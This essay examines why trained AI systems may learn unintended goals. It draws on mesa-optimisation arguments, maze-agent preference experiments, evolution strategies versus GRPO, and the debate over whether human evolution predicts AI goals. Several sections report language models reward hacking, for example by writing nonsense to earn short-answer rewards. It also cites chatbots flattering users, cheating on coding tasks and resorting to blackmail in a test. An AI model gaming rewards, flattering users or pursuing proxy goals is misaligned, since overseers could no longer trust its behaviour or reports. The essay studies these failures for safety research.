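O_base is the objective used in training, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. Training selects only on the policy's behaviour, so it can produce any O_mesa that leads to the right behaviour in training. A cleaning robot might maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, and do good work until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, and start vacuuming up the soil in a plant pot.

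Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxies like these. A proxy is often simpler to represent than the intended objective. It also saves computation, because the agent does not have to work out each time how its immediate aims serve a distant one. And it may need fewer parts, in which case gradual training would tend to produce it first.

One suggested partial remedy is to hard-code the optimisation. Programmers write the search algorithm, and training supplies only its objective, for example by teaching a network to predict the reward. This reduces the benefit of learning a second search, and training scores the network on the accuracy of its predictions instead of the behaviour they lead to. But the predictions can still be wrong in new conditions. If the network has seen only red doors, hard-coding the search gives it no further basis for predicting a reward for blue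 ones.

### Objections to the argument

It is hard to tell whether a network is a learned optimiser because the definition depends on how the network works inside. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lacked a precise general definition and the tools to check. The group offered theoretical arguments instead of examples because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

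Internal search may also matter less than the argument implies. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. The CoinRun agents skilfully ran past the coin, and researchers could observe this failure without showing that the agents compared plans. Habits learned in training can be enough for an agent to pursue the wrong outcome competently. An agent that does search is nevertheless more worrying, because it can find new ways to reach its objective where habits would fail.

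Varied training environments make internal search more useful, but they also give training more chances to separate the intended objective from its rivals. A single blue door in the training mazes would have rewarded agents that sought doors but not those that sought red. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that complex environments also contain more proxies to choose from.

Part of the case for expecting a wrong objective is that for every right objective that fits the training data, many wrong ones fit it too, so most learned optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong one. This counting argument works only if the search is about equally likely to find each objective that fits. By similar reasoning, large networks should nearly always memorise their training examples, since there are far more ways to fit those examples alone than to fit them and also classify new ones correctly.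 But trained networks often do well on held-out tests. So to predict a learned optimiser's objective, it is more useful to know which objectives training favours than how many fit the data.

### What predicted the goal in 298 agents

Brown and Young measured this directly in the maze experiments described earlier, in which agents learned to reach particular objects and then chose between pairs of objects. The agents saw each maze as an image, and each object had one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. Of the first 108 agents, 12 trained on one object and 96 trained on two. Most test pairs had no right answer because training had never specified which of two unfamiliar objects to prefer.

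The agents' choices depended partly on a preference for some features over others. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted agents most and black attracted them least. The preference for shape matches earlier findings about this type of image network, so it probably comes more from the network than from the task.

Goals also persisted. An agent trained first on one object and then on another still valued features of the first, even if the second did not share them. If the two objects had a feature in common, that feature became more attractive, while the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent preferred.

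Brown and Young built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. In this model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level.

Suppose that level is 4 and that all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, it already values the object at 2 because it values crosses. Training adds the missing 2 in equal shares, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" to 1, while "red" stays at 2. The agent now values a black cross at 4 and a red cross at 5, so it would usually choose the object from its earlier training over the one it learned to reach most recently, even though the reward was correct in both stages.

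The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing some features with one another. Brown and Young trained 190 more agents in mazes that contained irrelevant objects, then fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents, whose networks had 4.8 million weights each. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

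A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The study covers one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run of each training sequence. It shows that an agent's goal can be predictable even when the reward doesn't determine it, but the preference for crosses is unlikely to carry over to other agents.

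### Rewards chosen by evolution

People wrote the reward in those mazes, but in a 1991 experiment David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution supply it. Their simulated creatures had to find food and avoid predators, and each inherited two networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned during the creature's life to bring about situations that the first rated highly. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited their ratings with some changes. Populations that combined evolution and learning tended to survive longer than those with only one of the two.

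Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether the best internal reward for an agent is fitness itself. They searched through many possible rewards, though not by evolution, letting agents learn from each one and measuring the fitness those agents achieved.

In one of their worlds, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. Thirst did not count towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward favoured not being thirsty as well as not being hungry, and agents that learned from it achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded for fitness alone. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover by trial and error that going to the water lets it eat later, whereas the best reward increases as soon as the agent drinks.

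In another world, food appeared in closed boxes only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function gave agents reward for opening boxes from the start, when the boxes were empty, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues returned to these experiments in 2010 and developed the idea of an optimal reward for a given measure of fitness.

The gap between reward and fitness comes from the agents' limits. An agent that could work out all the consequences of its actions would do perfectly well with fitness as its reward. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the usual assumption that a designer's goals and an agent's goals should be the same may be wrong for agents with limited computing ability. Rewarding the thirst-avoiding agents only for fitness would make them worse at eating, so the mismatch is not a mistake in the search.

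An internal reward found by search can mislead the agent if the world changes. If thirsty agents became able to eat, trips to the water would waste time, but an agent with the old internal reward would keep making them. More learning would not fix this, because the agent learns from that same reward. It might even find a quicker route to the water. If food stopped appearing in boxes, the other agents would presumably go on opening them.

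These would be cases of goal misgeneralization. The agents would remain competent and the fitness measure would still be correct, but the internal reward would no longer promote fitness. Unlike CoinRun agents, which stop learning when training ends, an agent with an internal reward can adapt to new conditions and become better at pursuing the wrong thing. Only selection over further generations, or some other change to the reward, would bring the reward back into line with fitness.

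### Is evolution different from gradient descent?

Evolution is not essential to this result. Barto (2010) describes a method that calculates how an agent's fitness would change with each small change in its reward, then adjusts the reward to increase fitness. Starting from random rewards, this form of gradient ascent also found high-performing ones in the hunger-and-thirst world and the world with boxes.

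Hubinger and colleagues suggest one difference between biological evolution and ordinary deep learning. Evolution changes DNA, which guides the brain's growth, so a complicated brain has to come from a much shorter description. They call this an information funnel and think it favours compact solutions, including learned optimisers and simple proxies. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly. But this difference depends on what the search can alter, and an evolutionary algorithm that adds noise to every weight has no funnel either.

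### Evolution strategies and language models

Researchers have recently compared the two kinds of search on language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned models with billions of weights using *evolution strategies*. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise ε to the weights of each, and scores their answers. It then changes the original weights θ by a weighted average of the noise:

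θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_i ε_i

N is the number of copies, α sets the size of the change, and Z_i is the reward of copy i, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The algorithm therefore moves towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below it.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning by gradient descent, and these studies used a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. As *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains, most reinforcement learning explores by sampling different behaviour from one policy, whereas evolution strategies create several policies.

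Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they rewarded one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for short answers, without checking whether the answers were correct. Some GRPO runs produced a model that wrote a few nonsensical symbols. None of the models tuned with evolution strategies did this, although they earned similar rewards. Each setting had four runs.

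GRPO also stopped producing nonsense once the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Evolution strategies needed no such penalty. In the better of their two settings, they achieved an average reward of 0.919, and the model departed from its original behaviour by 0.813. The best GRPO setting without reward hacking achieved 0.911, with a departure of 1.591.

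Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, so it has many chances to find a trick by chance. The second is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of weights, because all the noisy copies contribute to the update. If a trick works only for a very precise setting of the weights, most of the copies near it will score badly. They acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence for their broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

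Commenters on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, an online post about the original version of the work, were sceptical. One argued that the two methods should behave similarly because both estimate the same slope of the expected reward. This holds when the noise is small, as in the proof by Whitelam and colleagues, but larger noise favours wide regions of good weights. Another commenter imagined 1,000 copies of the model, one of which found a trick worth 100 points while the rest scored 1. Under the formula above, that copy would have about 1,000 times the weight of any other, so the model would move towards the trick.

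The neighbourhood explanation also requires tricks to be more fragile than honest solutions, and there is little reason to expect this in general. In the program-repair data, incorrect patches that passed every test were far more common than correct ones. Nonsensical symbols may happen to be a fragile trick for a language model that has learned to write sentences. The post reports a couple of examples of hacking with evolution strategies, while the later text by Qiu and colleagues reports none.

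### Later comparisons

The comparison also depends on how well researchers set up the reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues reported that a small Llama model reached 16.8% accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown with evolution strategies and at most 14.9% with GRPO. With the same model and puzzle, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got 15.2% with evolution strategies but 37.6% with GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO did better in seven of the second paper's eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

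Abdi and colleagues also tested whether a model kept its earlier abilities. As they continued to tune a Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell by about 10% from its best level. Its accuracy stayed stable when they used GRPO instead.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the two methods could reach similar accuracy in very different ways. They tuned a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies moved the weights roughly 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, and most of that movement had nothing to do with the tasks. Many changes to the weights have no effect on the reward, so in those directions the algorithm just adds up random noise. The expected squared distance is

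α²dT/N

where d is the number of weights and T the number of rounds. With α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds, this gives a distance of about 87 after one task and 173 after four. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 and 173.00.

Such drift can change behaviour that the reward never measured. After tuning on mathematics with evolution strategies, the model's answers to chemistry questions had shifted by 0.62 units, compared with 0.01 with GRPO. Over the four tasks, evolution strategies lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. But evolution strategies improved the model's ability to follow instructions, which GRPO made slightly worse. On the first task alone, evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, much as Qiu and colleagues had found. Hoy and colleagues conclude that this advantage "is not universal".

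The two methods seem to produce models that behave differently. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that models tuned with evolution strategies, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, were more likely to solve a problem at least once when allowed several attempts. But Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues measured accuracy, forgetting and drift, so the evidence for the claim about reward hacking still comes largely from the experiment with short answers.

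Other evidence supports only part of that claim. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found much more reward hacking in the one trained by reinforcement learning, but it did not include a version tuned by evolution. AlphaEvolve's frequent exploits show that evolutionary search does not protect against hacking in general. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), an evolutionary search over prompts found about as many loopholes as reinforcement learning, though its strategies were less specific and less practical. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to capable models optimising proxies, whatever the details of their training.

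All of this concerns specification exploitation. Writing nonsense earned a high reward under the original conditions, so the experiment doesn't test which goal a model would pursue if two goals that had always coincided began to require different actions. Evolution strategies favour goals that survive small changes in the weights, but an accidental goal such as "go to anything red" might survive them just as well as the intended one. A direct test would be to train Brown and Young's maze agents with both methods and offer them the same pairs of objects.

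## Is human evolution evidence about the goals of trained AI?

Natural selection produced people, who have goals, without any engineer choosing those goals. Many writers on AI safety therefore treat people as evidence about what training will do to the goals of an AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection is a search. It kept the genes that left the most copies of themselves, whether through an animal's own offspring or through its relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive fitness.
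2. The people it produced mostly want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship.
3. In ancestral conditions, people who pursued these things tended to leave more descendants.
4. Modern conditions have separated the two. People now eat sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy, and have sex with contraception.
5. Training is also a search that keeps whatever scores well, so it too can produce agents whose goals match the score only in training.

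Most of the dispute is about the last step. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the common complaint that evolution is not a person and has no goal for people to depart from. But the essay also allows that fitness can serve as a loss function, and the five steps require only that.

### Grown and crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They contrast machines, which engineers craft from an understanding of the parts, with AI, which companies grow. AI developers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and they don't know what structures produce that behaviour. This is close to Flint's distinction between design and search.

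In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why a grown mind would acquire the wrong goals. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but it would need a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating. A slight urge to hide nuts required a much simpler brain, and squirrels with the urge survived more winters. Human taste has a similar history, since genes could link sweetness to pleasure far more easily than they could build in a concept of nutrition. Later, people became clever enough to make food that is sweeter than anything in nature and bad for them.

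Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots flatter their users because of a similar shallow drive. They say the training data fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" equally well. The flattery example is weaker than the squirrel example, because they also say that training often rewarded flattery. If so, the score was wrong, and the flattery is specification exploitation.

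Because a trained network is grown rather than crafted, nobody can tell what its goals are from how it was built, as they could with a hand-written planner. Showing that those goals will be bad requires a further argument.

### Beetles, butterflies and nest boxes

Biologists have documented many animals whose behaviour stopped serving reproduction when conditions changed. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call such a case an *evolutionary trap*. An animal keeps relying on a cue that predicted a good outcome until people suddenly changed the environment. According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in the worst cases animals prefer the option that gives them the lowest fitness.

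The most famous example is an Australian jewel beetle. The biologists Gwynne and Rentz noticed males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, so they set out four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), six males mounted the bottles, and no beetle left until the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. The researchers counted visits, not offspring, so they didn't measure the harm to reproduction, though it is easy to infer.

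Thiemann and Cipollini (2025), in *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap*, measured the harm to a North American butterfly, the falcate orangetip. It normally lays its eggs on a small native plant, but garlic mustard, a European relative of that plant, has invaded its forests. The researchers searched equal numbers of both plants for eggs in 23 plots in Ohio. In mid-April the butterflies preferred the native plant. A week later, when the garlic mustard was flowering more fully, they strongly preferred garlic mustard, which received more eggs overall.

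The researchers then raised larvae in the laboratory on one plant or the other. About 80% of the 24 larvae on the native plant survived the two-week test. All 25 on garlic mustard died, half of them within five days, usually after a single small bite.

An animal can also fall into a trap without preferring the worse option. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021, *Ecological traps*) put nest boxes in healthy Latvian pine forest and in forest that sawflies had stripped of needles. Great tits occupied about half the boxes in each forest and laid similar numbers of eggs. In the healthy forest, 17 of 29 pairs then laid a second clutch, but none did in the damaged forest.

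### Why a trap is weak evidence about goals

These cases show that selection can leave an animal relying on a cue that later fails. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a fixed response is enough to explain the behaviour. The rule "mount large, shiny brown things" would account for the beetle mounting a bottle. A beetle with the goal of fathering offspring should have tried something else when the bottle produced no result.

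The butterflies' preferences do not form a single goal either. When Thiemann and Cipollini offered larvae both plants at once, all but one moved to the native plant and fed there. The species therefore chooses food well but chooses badly where to lay eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares mention similar studies of beavers, which plugged holes at the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced.

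In the terms used for CoinRun, most traps are closer to capability failures. They resemble the networks that ate every second item because food and poison had always alternated. This classification is tentative, because researchers have documented traps more than they have studied the mental processes behind them, as *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* points out.

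Unlike animals caught in evolutionary traps, a couple who use contraception are planning ahead, with a recent invention, to have sex without having children, though evolution favoured both. That looks like competent pursuit of a goal. According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, biologists rarely call this a trap, and the usual term for humans is "evolutionary mismatch". The argument about AI goals therefore gets little support from the many animal cases and rests mainly on humans.

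### Byrnes: evolution is the wrong analogue

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to comparing evolution with training at all. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human thinking.) According to Byrnes, the comparison makes three assumptions. People write an automatic search that finds an inner algorithm. The search does most of the design work, so that people look at the result and cannot say how it operates. And the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the search still running. Byrnes expects AGI to satisfy two of these at most, and proposes a different comparison:

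| Human | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that people write to train the agent |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution does not appear in this table, because engineers have taken its place.

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect people to design learning algorithms rather than find them by automatic search. Engineers who wanted machines that flap their wings studied birds and aerodynamics, and did not breed machines over many generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this is because automatic search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation, sometimes weeks on a supercomputer, and rest on a few simple principles.

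The Lion optimiser is a partial exception, since an evolutionary search found it two years later. But that search started from a human-written optimiser, which is roughly what Byrnes would predict.

This leaves the argument about goals mostly intact. Byrnes is forecasting how people will build AGI, and says that either route involves "very difficult inner alignment problems", meaning problems in getting an agent's own goals to match its training objective. In today's language models, people wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent found the weights, so the search still largely determines the model's goals.

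The new comparison does change what the human case illustrates. If the genome corresponds to the training code, then the pleasure people take in sugar corresponds to a reward that programmers wrote. Someone who eats too much ice cream has learned to collect exactly that reward, but in an environment it wasn't designed for. An AI developer would then learn from the case about writing rewards, but little about how networks learn the wrong goals from correct rewards.

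### Pope: two levels of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) starts from the difference in speed between evolution and learning. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods for controlling it stop working. People who predict it often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

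Pope's explanation for that growth is specific to evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most animals, death erases everything the brain learned. Once human culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as it could have through evolution. AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computing into training one large model directly.

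Pope applies the same account to goals. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and its rewards, which do not include inclusive fitness. Evolution also cannot intervene when a person starts learning the wrong thing during their lifetime. Pope argues that to repeat the human outcome, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer search, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers can learn nothing from the resulting explosions.

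Pope also denies that modern life tests agents that evolution trained in the past. The CoinRun agents learned with the coin in one place, and the same agents then encountered it in another. No ancestral human grew up on the savannah and then encountered ice cream in the modern world. People who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it. Ancestral and modern people are therefore separate training runs of a similar system on different data, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently.

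This is a good objection to treating people as a larger CoinRun, but part of the parallel still holds. Each person learns new things, but the inherited rewards have changed much less. Those rewards matched fitness in one set of conditions and match it less well in another, like the evolved internal rewards discussed in the previous section. Some AI training has a similar structure. Developers often fit a reward model to human ratings and then train a language model against it, and the language model can learn to produce answers unlike any that people rated. When this happens, developers can collect new ratings, which is a faster response than any available to natural selection.

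### Replies and counter-replies

Pope concludes that if the mechanism behind the human case does not apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) calls this "quite a leap" and argues that the same standard would rule out most comparisons with history. The objection is partly fair, but a comparison still needs a mechanism that both cases share. Pope may have shown that evolution and AI training share no mechanism for sudden jumps in ability, but they do share one for goals, because in both cases aims that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

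A reader of Pope's essay asked whether newer models had brought the two levels back, since they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and training may judge only the answer. Another reader replied that developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning itself, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. This difference depends on developers choosing to train on the reasoning. A second difference is that the model keeps what it has learned from one chain to the next, including what it knows about human values.

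Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raise a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. Because evolution works through a genome, which contains none of what the brain will learn, they compare training to upbringing instead. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". But this person grows up and lives in the same culture. The example shows that training works under the conditions in which it took place, which nobody disputes, but not what happens when those conditions change.

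Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between the two searches but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes and say selection could add only a handful of bits to it per generation. They argue that genes had no room for a full guide to when lying is useful, so making people care about honesty was a simpler way to make them seem honest. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendliness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy also began as a shortcut, when early humans used their own brains to model other people's. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it could use this way.

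Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these are guesses about prehistory. The guesses also weaken the argument from evolution, because if the two searches differ so much that human kindness is no guide to AI, then human fondness for sugar is not much of a guide either. The squirrel story depends on a strong pull towards simple instincts, which they believe is weaker in gradient descent. They answer that the squirrel is only one example of how growing a mind can go wrong. This makes their conclusion safer, but it also makes evolution weaker evidence for it.

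### What carries over

| Feature of the human case | Gradient-trained AI | Artificial evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Different aims can earn the same score | Yes | Yes |
| Simple stand-ins are easier to find than the real target | Probably, but less strongly | Mostly when a short description has to produce a large brain |
| Each agent learns afresh from an inherited reward | Usually not | Only if the search evolves the reward |
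| Nobody corrects the agent when conditions change | Only if developers stop checking and retraining | The same |

Using an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent does not guarantee a closer match to human evolution. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures match the human case well, since they inherited a way of rating their situation and learned from those ratings. But an algorithm that adds noise to every weight of a network matches it hardly better than gradient descent does.

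The human case is least needed as evidence for the feature that carries over everywhere, because CoinRun already shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, with a single training process and no genome. The human case might add a sense of scale, since people are far more capable than a CoinRun agent and their aims have moved a long way from fitness. But Pope's objection casts doubt on using the size of that gap as evidence about AI, because the gap may come from the features in the table that AI training mostly lacks.

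### What would count against the analogy

Barnett and colleagues complain that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that trained AI has alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that misbehaviour by chatbots, such as cheating on coding tasks and blackmail in a test, is what one would expect from AI with such drives. They call chatbots' good behaviour weak evidence against the theory, because training rewarded the models for seeming friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that all the misbehaviour they cite is distinctly human, so it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

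Friendly behaviour under familiar conditions is weak evidence about an AI's goal, since an AI with either the intended goal or a rival one would show it. Misbehaviour that training may have rewarded, such as flattery, is also weak evidence for the same reason. Useful evidence has to come from conditions in which these goals would lead to different actions.

One such observation would be the successful prediction of an AI's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". Brown and Young predicted the preferences of their maze agents from training history alone, which counts against this claim for very simple agents. If researchers could do the same for large language models, and their predictions were accurate in situations that other people chose, the comparison with evolution would be much weaker.

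In humans, the gap between aims and fitness widened as people became cleverer and gained more options. To see whether AI follows the same pattern, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable agents on the same ambiguous tasks, then test them in situations where the possible goals call for different behavior. If the more capable agents kept to the intended goal more often, that would be evidence against the analogy. Researchers could also test Pope's explanation by training some agents on a reward and evolving an internal reward for others, using the same ambiguous tasks. If the second group departed much further from the intended goal, that would suggest that the human gap comes from having two levels of learning and is little evidence about an AI with one.

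## Which changes to the process reduce these failures?

Anyone who runs an artificial search can change how it selects candidates, whereas nobody could adjust how natural selection shaped people. The most direct change is to test candidates in more of the conditions they will meet later. The search for Lion did this with staged tests, and NAS-OoD did it with altered images. Hardware researchers were already trying this in the 1990s.

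### Testing circuits on several chips

Thompson's tone discriminator worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. Thompson reasoned that if evolution had made the circuit tolerate those temperatures, it might also make a circuit tolerate other differences it encountered during selection. Thompson planned to load each candidate onto about ten chips of the same type, taken from separate manufacturing batches to make them as different as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would also differ. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all of these conditions. The chips could run side by side, so evolution would take no longer than before.

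Thompson warned that success was not certain, since no test could include every combination of conditions. The later experiment had to allow for seven conditions: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. With only three settings for each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing one candidate in all of them would take about three hours on one chip.

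Thompson instead continued evolving the final population from his original run on five chips held at the extremes of the permitted conditions, as Gordon and Bentley describe in *Evolving Hardware*. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and the circuits had already evolved to perform the task under easier conditions.

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) repeated the tone task under varied conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal that circuits could use or ignore. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used the clock and behaved exactly as a digital simulation predicted, which the original circuit never had. Evolution had therefore found, without being forced to, a design that engineers can model, although it was still full of brief signals that a digital designer would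 avoid.

The clock and the varied tests were introduced together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The clock gave circuits a steadier time reference than their own components, but without varied tests, a circuit that used the clock would have scored no better than one that used a quirk of the silicon.

A design can also lose its robustness if later tests don't check for it. Stoica and colleagues took circuits that worked perfectly in ordinary conditions and evolved them for 200 more generations at extreme temperatures. Afterward, the circuits often performed worse at ordinary temperatures.

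### Choosing which faults to test

Broken parts can also create too many conditions to test. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson (1995) studied an evolved controller that kept a robot away from walls. Its behaviour depended partly on 32 bits of memory, any of which might become stuck at the wrong value. Testing 32 faults is easy, but a larger system has too many possible faults to test on every candidate.

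Testing candidates on a random sample of faults rewards luck. Suppose one of the 32 faults would be disastrous for a candidate, and each evaluation tests four faults chosen at random. The candidate will avoid the disastrous fault in 87.5% of evaluations on average, so it will usually outscore a candidate that survives every fault but performs slightly worse otherwise.

Thompson suggested borrowing a method from Daniel Hillis, who had evolved sorting networks alongside the lists used to test them. The networks scored points for sorting the lists, and the lists for exposing mistakes in the networks. As the networks improved, the lists came to test mainly the weaknesses that remained. Hillis found that this worked better than simply varying the lists. Thompson saw a risk that the two populations could cycle, each losing earlier progress as it adapted to the other.

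In a later experiment that Gordon and Bentley describe, Thompson tested controllers only on the fault that did the most damage to a typical member of the population. At first the controllers lost their tolerance of other faults while they adapted to the worst one. Eventually evolution found controllers that tolerated any single fault.

Evolution also provides a little robustness without any special tests, because mutation varies the candidates. Thompson showed this with strings of five bits. 00000 had a fitness of 10, but every string within three changes of it had a fitness of zero. 11111 had a fitness of 9, and changing any one of its bits still left a fitness of 5. With an average of one mutation per copy, copies of 00000 have an expected fitness of about 3.3, and copies of 11111 about 5.0. Populations that started at 00000 nearly always moved to the area around 11111.

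The benefit was small on more typical, randomly generated problems. A single mutation reduced fitness by 5% less in evolved solutions than in equally good solutions found by exhaustive search. The benefit applies only to faults that resemble mutations, such as a stuck memory bit, and Thompson did not know whether it was large enough to be useful.

### Adding noise to simulations

Robots are slow to test, so researchers often evolve robot controllers in simulation. Evolution can exploit any error in the simulator. For example, Gordon and Bentley report that many circuits evolved in a standard electronics simulator were impractical because they relied on extremely high currents, which the simulator did not prevent.

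Adding realistic noise to a simulation can help controllers evolved there work on a real robot. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested this with a small wheeled robot by varying the random noise in its simulated sensors and motors. They compared no noise, noise at the level they had measured on the real robot, and twice that level. Controllers transferred best when the simulated noise matched the real noise. With too little, they relied on a precision that the real robot lacked. With too much, some came to depend on extra noise that the real robot didn't have.

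In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi turned this into a general method that does not need an accurate simulator. The modeller lists the few real-world features that the behaviour needs and simulates those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulation is a by-product of how it was written, so the modeller varies it at random between trials. For instance, if the simulator cannot calculate collisions properly, it can give each collision a random result. A controller that benefits from bouncing off a wall in one trial will be penalised for it in another, so only controllers that avoid walls score well consistently. The modeller also varies the needed features slightly, so that controllers tolerate small errors in them.

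Jakobi evolved a controller this way for a robot that travelled down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a junction. The controller worked on the real robot, even though the simulation was crude.

Stoica and colleagues used a related method for circuits. They tested some candidates in each generation in simulation and others on a real chip, so a design that depended on a peculiarity of the simulator or the chip would tend to fail in the other.

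Jakobi's method makes accidental features of the simulation unreliable so that evolution can't use them, much as placing the coin randomly in CoinRun makes going right an unreliable way to reach it. But the modeller has to decide which features the behaviour needs. If the modeller mistakes an accidental feature for an essential one, it stays constant and evolution can use it.

### Goals that change but share parts

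The experiments above vary the conditions while the task stays the same. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon varied the task in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and switched every 20 generations between two goals:

- G1 = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- G2 = (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals therefore require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the answers. The four inputs can take 16 combinations of values:

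| X XOR Y | Z XOR W | Input combinations | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 4 | False | False |
| False | True | 4 | False | True |
| True | False | 4 | False | True |
| True | True | 4 | True | True |

A circuit that computes G1 perfectly gives the right answer for G2 on only 8 of the 16 input combinations, no better than guessing. How quickly it can adapt to G2 depends on its structure. If one part computes X XOR Y, another computes Z XOR W and a third combines them, a small change to the third part is enough. If the circuit mixes the comparisons, much of it may have to change.

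Evolution usually produced circuits without clear parts when the goal was fixed, but with the alternating goals it produced circuits with separate parts for the two comparisons, and these circuits adapted to each switch within a few generations. Changing goals that shared no sub-problems did not have this effect, and the modular structure decayed once the goal stopped changing. These results qualify Flint's expectation that search produces tangles, since selection can favour separable parts if the goals keep changing but share sub-problems.

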